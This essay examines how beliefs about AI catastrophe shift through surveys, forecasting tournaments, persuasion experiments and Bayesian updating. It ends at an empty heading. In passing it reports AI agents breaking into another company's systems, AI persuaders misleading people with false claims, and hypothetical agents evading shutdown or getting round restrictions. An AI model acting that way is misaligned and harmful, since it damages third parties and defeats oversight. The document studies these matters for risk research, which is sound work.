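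Public First also asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could use these results to report either that one American in six expects AI to destroy humanity or that nearly two-thirds (63%) see at least a moderate risk of it. Neither figure can be compared with the 62% from Reuters/Ipsos to show a trend, even though 63% is close to it.

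Experts are just as sensitive to this. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers in its survey named the threat of out-of-control AI to human existence as their greatest worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the two surveys asked about different things. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening.

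In the most extreme example, a study cited by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues asked American college graduates to estimate the risk to humanity from AI, using two versions of the question. One version gave the odds of some very unlikely events as examples, and the answers to the two versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. Most people evidently have no settled estimate, which is a good reason to compare only answers to the same question.

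### Changes that cancel out

Even when polls repeat a question exactly, their totals can hide changes of mind that cancel out. Suppose 50 out of 100 people are worried about AI in one poll. Over the next year, ten of them try a chatbot, see it fail at simple arithmetic and stop worrying, while ten others read about a break-in and start worrying. The total in the next poll is again 50, even though 20 people have changed their minds.

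Something like this may have happened among researchers before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of new respondents and some people who had already answered in 2016. The new respondents gave human-level AI an even chance by 2060, only two years later than the paper's figure for the 2016 survey, so opinion in the field appeared to have barely changed. But the people who answered both times had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. There were few of them, and the change was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. Still, this is the only one of these results that follows the same researchers over time, and it suggests that their views were less stable than the totals imply.

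A survey's overall result can also change when nobody has changed their mind. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published, and the field has grown very quickly. A student who took up machine learning because ChatGPT impressed her probably expects faster progress than a professor who has been waiting for it since the 1980s. As students like her start publishing and older professors retire, the average predicted date gets earlier. This can't account for much of a thirteen-year shift in little more than a year, but it could account for some of the slower changes, such as the growing support for safety research between 2016 and 2022.

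Asking the same people twice would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show why their views changed. Somebody who used GPT-4 in March 2023 had probably read about it first and talked about it afterwards, and might also have heard Hinton on the radio by May. To find out which of these mattered, a researcher has to randomly assign people to hear the argument or use the model.

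## Experiments on what argument and direct experience do to belief

Researchers have run far more experiments on arguments about AI than on demonstrations, because it is easier to give participants an essay to read than to show them a dangerous AI system. In the best-known experiments on arguments, intelligent people debated the risk of extinction for weeks or months, some of them for prize money, and disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

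### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast accurately. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The Extinction Tournament* that participants competed in teams for money, and that the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions.

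The experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Prizes can't do much to improve a forecast about 2100, because nobody will know for decades who was right.

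The institute has since scored 38 of the short-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The experts expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI advances that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. This is a reason to trust the experts slightly more about when AI advances will happen, but hardly a reason to trust them more about whether AI can be controlled.

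The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the tournament tested how argument affected the beliefs of people who had not used ChatGPT.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

Critics doubted that the tournament had given the arguments a fair test. Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the case for extinction from AI, and he thought a couple of months was too little time to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. One participant didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

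The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and similar people expected to put the risk above 10%. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views.

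| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically useful mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other very severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
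| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the control premise, because an AI takeover of the world that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups still disagreed so much.

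Even the fall from 25% to 20% during the debate owed little to the sceptics and more to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. One of these went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing AI research now seemed more feasible. Only one of the six cited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

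The project is weaker evidence about argument in general than it may seem, because the institute recruited people who still disagreed. That made sense for finding out why disagreement persists, but it left out people who had already changed their minds because of argument. A superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to put the risk at 5% could not join the sceptics, and someone who had been talked out of their concern could not join the concerned group.

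Opponents who work together also often hold on to their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done research with their opponents. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

### What each side said would change its mind

Both groups thought AI would probably do nearly all mental work better than people by 2100, so they did not disagree about timing on the scale of a century. The concerned participants reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and thought it would be very hard to kill everybody. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast anything.

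Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be more worried if testers found such an AI. The concerned participants would be less worried if testers had found none by 2030, because models would have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

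A typical pair, with one person from each group, gave forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart. They expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%. The 5% figure averages over both possible answers, so a clear finding of danger could move a sceptic by much more.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a made-up sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming discovery. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.41%. Even after more than tripling, her estimate would still be far below the concerned group's. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

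The sceptics' other strong cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were mostly about whether research on making AI safe would succeed. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy in the next few years were not strong cruxes. Most of what impressed people who became concerned after ChatGPT was progress of this sort, but the sceptics in this project wanted demonstrations of danger.

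These were predictions about their own reactions, and people who say they will change their minds can find reasons not to. The institute could ask the same 22 people again now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. An agent can attack another company's computers without being able to survive a shutdown, so the break-in is not the discovery described in the crux, but it is close enough to show whether the sceptics are moving in the direction they predicted.

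Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Treating a peer's change of mind as evidence is sensible if the peer has seen something new. But if everyone is waiting for everyone else, a whole group can stay calm in a real emergency, as in a well-known experiment where people sat still while a room filled with smoke.

Some of these sceptics probably count as concerned in the sense used here. One considered a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

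### Interviews with 97 researchers, and a talk at Harvard

One-to-one conversation seemed to work better. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. They discussed why it might be hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and why an AI might have reasons to resist correction. Five or six months later, Gates emailed to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 51% said it had.

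That is an impressive figure for a single conversation, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted for the follow-up replied. But the study had no control group of similar people who answered the same question later without having had the conversation.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the researchers would have changed their minds anyway. Google announced PaLM, the model that explained jokes to Hinton, between the interviews and the follow-up. A researcher who became more worried in April might have attributed this to an interview in March. Others may have said yes out of politeness because their interviewer was asking. The question also allowed only a yes or no answer, so someone who left the interview thinking the subject was silly could truthfully answer yes.

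Gates could have dealt with much of this by interviewing half the volunteers about AI risk and the other half about an unrelated対 topic such as computer chips, then asking everyone the same questions about AI risk before and after. Suppose 51% of the first group and 35% of the second had changed their views by the autumn. The conversation about risk would then account for about 16 points, not 51. If 51% of the second group had also changed their views, the conversation about risk would account for none of the change.

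Random selection didn't fully prevent bias either. The invitation sensibly didn't mention AI safety, but Gates says few people accepted and those who did were probably friendlier than average. Friendly people may be easier to persuade, or may just speak more kindly about the conversation afterwards.

Evidence from a talk at Harvard in March 2026 has the same weakness. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the evening's moderator, compares the answers of 89 people before and after. They answered a version of AI Impacts' direct question about extinction, with the instruction to assume that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These people had chosen to attend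 a talk with an alarming title by a man who thinks AI will probably kill them, and they filled in the second survey minutes after hearing him.

Everyone in the audience heard the same talk, but their responses differed with how much they already knew. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Gates's interviews gave a faint hint of the same pattern, with people new to the subject perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect.

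This would help explain why the forecasters hardly moved. A good argument changes someone's mind mainly the first time she hears it, and by April 2023 the people in the institute's second project had heard most of the arguments. Another possible explanation is that beginners can't yet see what is wrong with an argument. Ten experts are too few to decide between the two explanations.

### When the better persuader wins

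Suppose a good argument does convert people. Outsiders would still want to know whether it converts them because it is true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far skill alone can move opinion. Nearly 7,000 people had text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Most conversations covered a set of ten British policy questions, and people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the positions and were paid to research them.

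People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the position than people who had only chatted about something neutral. Those who talked to an AI moved 4.6 points further still. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive. They matched it only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages as short as a person's, and as slowly.

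The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 at human speed. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their beliefs than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

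This experiment had a persuader on only one side of each position, so it doesn't show that the AI could also have won from the other side. Costello and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing that in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The AI could talk people into the theory as well as out of it. The researchers later told participants if the AI had deceived them, and had it correct its false claims.

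If a skilled persuader can convince people of either side, being convinced by her is poor evidence that she is right. If she convinces 60% of listeners when her claim is true and 50% when it is false, a listener who began undecided and is now convinced should be only about 55% confident in the claim, because she is nearly as convincing when she is wrong. If she still convinced 60% of listeners of a true claim but only 10% of a false one, the same listener should be about 86% confident.

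A person converted by an argument needs a better reason to believe it than having found it convincing. She can get evidence from the argument itself by looking for the step most likely to fail, finding out what the best critics say about it, and checking the facts it relies on. The same caution applies to people who have been talked out of worrying, since a reassuring speaker may be just as skilled. Tone can also change belief without adding evidence. In one experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI raised people's sense of the risk more than a hopeful one did.

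When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This makes it harder to take Gates's 51% at face value, though the effect of a long interview with a researcher about her own field would probably last longer than that of 14 minutes of text about British policy. It also suggests that something besides the writing itself influenced people who are still worried years after reading a book. They may have checked the argument or joined a group of friends who kept repeating it.

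### A gamble described and a gamble sampled

People who learn about a danger from experience make a different mistake. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), using choices between simple gambles. In one, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble is slightly worse, because it loses 3.2 points on average.

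Half the participants read these odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click showed one outcome, and they could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who had read the odds and 72% of those who had clicked.

The readers seem to have given the rare loss too much weight. People usually prefer a gamble to a certain loss. When Hertwig and colleagues offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4, 72% of readers took the gamble, although its average loss is also 3.2 points. They became cautious when the loss was large and unlikely.

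The people who clicked gave the rare loss too little weight, partly because they saw so few outcomes. They typically clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times on each button. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss, so the gamble looks safe to her. People also paid more attention to their latest clicks, which usually showed nothing bad. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain most of the difference. If they are right, the people who clicked reasoned well enough from misleading experience.

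Either explanation is a problem for anyone who plans to wait and see whether AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. The chance of five years without one is then 95%, compared with 99.5% if the yearly chance were 0.1%. Because these probabilities are so close, five quiet years give very little reason to believe the lower figure, although daily use of a harmless chatbot may make it feel right.

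The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. Readers in the experiment knew the true odds, but no one knows the true odds of an AI catastrophe. If readers overweight rare disasters even when the odds are correct, people who read a vivid book about extinction may do so too, and they may start from the wrong odds. Also, every click of the button offered the same gamble, while each new AI model is a different system, so a long safe record with weak models may be little evidence that strong ones are safe.

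In one respect, experience should work better for AI than for the buttons. Players of the gamble lost either 32 points or nothing, so they had no near misses to learn from. AI systems fail in small ways before they could fail in a very large one, and people who pay attention to the small failures can learn about the danger without living through the large one, though they still need an argument to connect the small failures to the large one.

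### Demonstrations compared with arguments

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). They hired more than 1,500 workers for online tasks and randomly varied whether each had a human or an algorithm as a boss, and what each read about AI during the tasks. Weeks later, the workers managed by the algorithm had much the same views as the others on whether governments should use AI in policing, welfare or education. This was true whether their experience had been good or bad. Reading did change people's views. Sceptical workers became more supportive after learning about benefits such as consistency, and support fell among workers who read about racial bias.

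This favours argument, but only slightly. An algorithm that hands out tasks is not very impressive, and a worker who dislikes having one as her boss has learnt little about whether AI would run a welfare office well. Those who read about bias had learnt something relevant to that question.

In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia randomly assigned some of their 1,041 British participants to use generative AI. Using it did not make people feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology. Here too, the result may not carry over to fears about losing control of AI, because the research was about automation and support for social policy. It does fit the earlier American poll in which people who had tried AI were less concerned, and random assignment in this study rules out the explanation that only enthusiasts had tried it.

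Focus groups provide weaker evidence on the other side. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to a message about AI risk. In July, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified and no longer saw catastrophe as a far-fetched scare story.

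The company did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The July message relied on testimony from businessmen, not on a careful argument. In August, people only heard a story about an AI demonstration, as did nearly everyone else who learnt of the break-in.

Other experiments have compared one kind of reading with another. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some people a packet of articles about severe risks from AI and others packets that described AI systems in either more or less human terms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and found them much more worried about present harms, according to Neuroscience News. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned members of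 the public or policymakers either to watch an AI system do something alarming or to read the case for concern, and then compared their beliefs about catastrophe.

Such an experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could recruit people who have thought little about AI and randomly divide them into four groups. One group would read a good essay arguing for concern. Another would watch an agent in a sealed test environment get round a restriction to finish its task. A third would read an account of what the agent did, to separate the effect of seeing it from that of being told about it. A control group would read and watch something unrelated. Everyone would estimate the chance of human-level AI within twenty years and the chance that people would lose control of it, and say whether they wanted action now. They would answer these questions before the experiment, just afterwards and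 six months later. Asking for the two estimates separately would show which belief had changed.

Two further groups would test whether people were following the evidence. One would read the essay with a crucial step replaced by a bad one. If this version persuaded as many people as the sound essay, readers would be responding to the writing rather than the argument. The other group would watch an agent that respected the restriction. If they became as worried as the people who watched the original agent, their worry would come from the spectacle and not from what the agent did.

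If people's estimates differ from one another by about 25 points, which is plausible for a question like this, the researchers would need about 600 people in each group, or 3,600 altogether, to detect a difference of four points reliably. They could not realistically recruit that many legislators, but with 100 legislative staff in each group they could still detect a difference of ten points.

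## What probability theory says about changing one's mind on seeing a new system

An experiment can show how far people's beliefs moved, but judging whether they moved too far requires a standard, which usually comes from probability theory. By that standard, people who became alarmed about AI in 2023 should already have felt much of that alarm if they could have predicted it.

Joe Carlsmith, whose six premises opened this discussion, worked through this consequence in his May 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*, published two months after GPT-4 came out. The essay is partly about his own mistakes.

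### Convinced in the head but not the gut

Carlsmith first heard about the danger in 2013, from a man who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the other man didn't laugh. After talking to more people and reading *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith found the argument strong enough to take seriously.

It still didn't feel real to him. He could picture burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but he couldn't picture an AI killing him. Late one night at the institute, where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked someone passing through the kitchen how to imagine it, and they said "whirling knives".

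At the time, he thought his lack of fear might mean the argument was wrong. He now trusts that feeling less because of how he reacted to new systems. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried one of the new ones. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party. Looking at the picture, he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a computer simulation himself. But a friend had told him months earlier that such programs were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so he learned almost nothing new from the paper.

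Argument had therefore convinced Carlsmith years before ChatGPT, and demonstrations later made him afraid. If he had started to take the danger seriously only when he felt afraid, his story would have looked much like those of the people who changed their minds in 2023.

### Today's credence is an average

He applies the rule that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each.

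She can still predict which way her mind will probably change. Suppose she is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, moving from 99% to 100%, but there is a 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero. The 99% chance of gaining one point exactly balances the 1% chance of losing 99.

Carlsmith's example about AI uses GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Imagine someone who gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%. If it isn't, she will put it at 10%. Her credence today should be:

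0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But she has to guess today how worried the frightening model would make her, while it is still far away. She may guess that seeing it would bring her only to 20%. The same sum then gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. This is too low because she has underestimated how alarmed she will be, even though her arithmetic and her forecast of the technology are sound.

This inconsistency could cost her money. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and supposes that somebody could collect. She agrees today to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, since she expects it to be worth only $20 to her by then. GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, her credence rises to 50%, and she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

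### How often a credence can multiply

The averaging rule also limits how likely a large rise in credence can be. A person should put the chance that her credence will ever reach *k* times its present size at no more than 1 in *k*, which is 50% for a doubling and 10% for a tenfold rise.

Suppose a woman puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will one day put it at 10%. Even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, her average future estimate would be 30% of 10%, or 3%, which is three times her current one. For the two to be equal, as probability theory requires, the chance of reaching 10% can be at most one in ten. This holds even if she expects to reach 10% only briefly, because she can take the average over her estimate when she first reaches 10%, or at the end if she never does.

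Someone with a very low estimate of the risk should therefore think it very unlikely that they will ever hold a much higher one. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, although he also doubts that estimating it makes sense. Someone who holds that figure consistently should see at most one chance in 10,000 of their estimate ever reaching 0.2%. If an impressive new model made them feel that the risk was about 1%, their estimate would have risen to a level they should have given no more than about one chance in 50,000 of ever reaching.

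Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people who are waiting for respectable support. Someone might put the risk below one in a thousand but expect to raise his estimate above 1% if a leading scientific journal published the case for it. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of such an article, his estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

The limit applies equally to people who expect disaster. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives safety a probability of 0.01%, so she should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever raise that to 1%. People also shouldn't expect to keep changing their minds back and forth. Someone at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent. Carlsmith admits that his own worry varies a good deal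 from day to day, and wonders whether people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once.

### When a rise in worry is predictable

A person who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, because evidence tends to point towards the truth and she thinks the truth is reassuring. If she keeps getting more worried, her estimate may be wrong. There are exceptions, and AI may be one.

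Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile you will probably see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. You can predict this rise now, even though you also expect to survive.

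Your estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 10% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, which averages out at 8%, so the rule still holds. But seeing no sign can raise your estimate only from 8% to 10%. If you see no sign and put your chance of dying at 50%, you must either have learnt something about the size of the waterfall or never have believed your earlier figures.

Someone who expects human-level AI by 2070 and thinks it will probably be safe should become a little more worried before she becomes less worried, because each year of continued progress makes the AI's arrival more likely. This holds only if she can't learn much beforehand about whether the AI can be controlled. If dangerous AI would be preceded by warning signs, seeing none should make her less worried.

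Carlsmith found that his own published estimate failed this sort of check. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that powerful AI systems able to plan and act would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. He was therefore predicting that if he ever saw machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. But when he imagined seeing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

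He soon more than doubled the estimate, from 5% to above 10%. Learning for certain that the machines were coming could have raised it only to about 8%, so the rest of the rise must have come from a change in how dangerous he thought they would be. He made the correction before ChatGPT existed, by thinking about his own numbers. Under the rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a rise had less than an even chance of happening. He isn't sure whether he received enough new evidence to justify it, and thinks he may have been wrong.

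### A convert of 2023

The same arithmetic shows when a sudden change of mind makes sense. Suppose that, before GPT-4, a researcher gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 20% chance that, if it arrived, people would lose control of it with catastrophic results. If we assume for simplicity that there is no risk without such AI, her estimate of the risk over those 20 years was 2%.

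Then she tries GPT-4. Her credence in human-level AI within 20 years rises to 90%, while her opinion of how controllable it would be stays the same. Her estimate of the risk rises ninefold, from 2% to 18%. Under the 1-in-*k* limit, she should have given such a rise at most a one-in-nine chance before she tried the system.

Suppose that, some years earlier, she had given only a 10% chance that anyone would build a system this good by 2023. Then probability theory allows the ninefold rise, since she reacted as she should to an outcome she had thought unlikely. But if GPT-4 had been disappointing, her credence in human-level AI within 20 years would have had to fall to about 1%, so that the weighted average across both outcomes equalled her original 10%.

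Suppose a colleague started with the same 10% and 20%, but had read about the steady progress of language models and gave an 80% chance to a system as good as GPT-4 by 2023. Her 10% was already an average over futures with and without such a system, so seeing the one she expected can't move her nearly as far. Even if she thought human-level AI was impossible without such a system, seeing one could raise her 10% only to 10% ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%.

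| | Surprised by GPT-4 | Had expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier chance given to a system this good by 2023 | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of human-level AI within 20 years, before | 10% | 10% |
| Highest figure that seeing the system can justify | 100% | 12.5% |
| Risk within 20 years, before | 2% | 2% |
| Highest risk that seeing the system can justify | 20% | 2.5% |

If the colleague nevertheless goes to 18%, one of her estimates was wrong. She may be overreacting now, or perhaps she should have been at 14% or more all along, since she saw an 80% chance of a system that would take her to 18%. The rule doesn't settle which, but either way GPT-4 didn't justify the whole rise.

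Bengio's change of forecast is like the surprised researcher's, because ChatGPT did better than Bengio had expected. Outsiders can't observe surprise, though, so a forecast written down beforehand is much better evidence of it than a remembered one.

The size of the rise also depends on the period the estimate covers. Suppose the surprised researcher had always been almost certain that human-level AI would arrive eventually. Then her estimate of the risk over all time was about 20% before GPT-4 and is still about 20%. Seeing GPT-4 convinced her that the same danger was closer, which is a good reason to act sooner.

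Most people had no such figures in mind before 2023, which limits how strictly anyone should apply the rule to them. Carlsmith imagines someone demanding to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, and the questioner accuses them of changing their mind by a factor of ten billion in a second. Nobody should take that accusation seriously. Carlsmith also warns against keeping a new estimate low just to match an old one. If the old figure was careless, it is better to say "oops" and correct it.

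### Why an argument can move belief without new data

In the strictest version of probability theory, only new evidence, such as a surprising machine, can give someone a reason to change her mind. A person who follows the rules perfectly is already certain of every logical truth and sees everything that follows from what she knows, so an argument can't teach her anything. By that standard, Yudkowsky and Good could never have had a good reason to change their minds by thinking.

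The philosopher Clark Glymour found a related difficulty in the history of science. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more with each orbit than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein calculated in 1915 that his new theory of gravity accounted for it. He became more confident in the theory, and almost everybody thinks he was right to.

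Yet the standard formula doesn't let his confidence rise. In that formula, the probability of a theory given some evidence is:

P(theory, given the evidence) = P(theory) × P(evidence, given the theory) ÷ P(evidence)

Astronomers already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so the probability of that evidence was 1, both on its own and given Einstein's theory. Bayes' theorem therefore multiplies and divides his confidence in the theory by 1, which leaves it unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

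Jefferys disputes that the difficulty is real in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, where he says that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. A common response to the problem is to ask how much the evidence would have raised people's confidence if they hadn't already known it. That explains why Mercury's orbit is good evidence for general relativity, but not why Einstein became more confident in 1915, when he already knew about the orbit.

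Garber gives a more direct answer in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Einstein had known about Mercury's orbit for years, but he didn't learn until 1915 that his theory implied it. A person with perfect logic would have seen the connection immediately, but Garber doesn't think a rational person needs perfect logic. He argues that it is no more irrational to be ignorant of the smallest prime number above a million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

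Garber adds that if a scientist designs a theory specifically to account for some fact, the theory's success shouldn't raise her confidence further, because she knew all along that it would account for that fact. Likewise, if a writer revises his story about dangerous AI after every incident, the story's fit with those incidents is no extra reason to believe it.

Many conversions through argument are like Einstein's calculation. In 2001 a programmer might have known that computers follow their instructions literally, that people often state their wishes badly, and that a more capable machine pursues its target more effectively, but never have put these facts together. If someone then showed her what they implied together, her credence in the control premise should have risen, even though she had observed nothing new.

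Garber's answer doesn't cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student who learns that Einstein's theory explains Mercury's orbit before she knows anything else about the theory. She rightly becomes less confident in Newton's theory. But she never considered Einstein's theory while unsure whether it explained the orbit, so she can't have changed her view by discovering the connection.

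Many people first encounter the idea that AI could be uncontrollable in the middle of an argument for it. One suggestion is that people who learn of a new possibility should give it some probability and keep the others in the same proportion to each other. Suppose a man has thought of only two futures, one in which AI disappoints and one in which it becomes a useful tool. He considers the second twice as likely, so he gives them probabilities of one third and two thirds. A friend then describes a future in which AI escapes control. If he considers it as likely as disappointment, he should now give disappointment a quarter, the useful tool a half and escape a quarter. He is right to lower the first two, although nothing in the world has changed. The suggestion doesn't determine how likely he should consider the third.

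*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is one attempt to work out exact rules for changing one's mind by thinking. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name. The paper contrasts two reasons for not knowing what a computer will print. The computer's input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, and thinking won't reveal how the coin landed. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which a person could also determine by thinking alone.

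"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so someone who gives the claim a 50% chance will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Roughly, her credences are good enough if no trader using a reasonably fast method could make unlimited money from her while risking only limited losses. If she can't yet work out a distant digit of π, she should give about a 10% chance that it is a 7, and change her price as she calculates.

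Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. They acknowledge that their program is far too inefficient for practical use, so nobody could use it to work out how worried to be about AI. But they showed that credences can change in an orderly way through thought alone. In their system, a good reasoner also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones, which resembles the averaging rule.

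People who have put off reading the case for concern may already have reason to be more worried. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 2%, but is sure from what her friends have told her that reading *Superintelligence* would raise her estimate to 20%. She should raise it before she reads the book, unless she expects the book to convince her whether or not it is right.

### The case against trusting arguments

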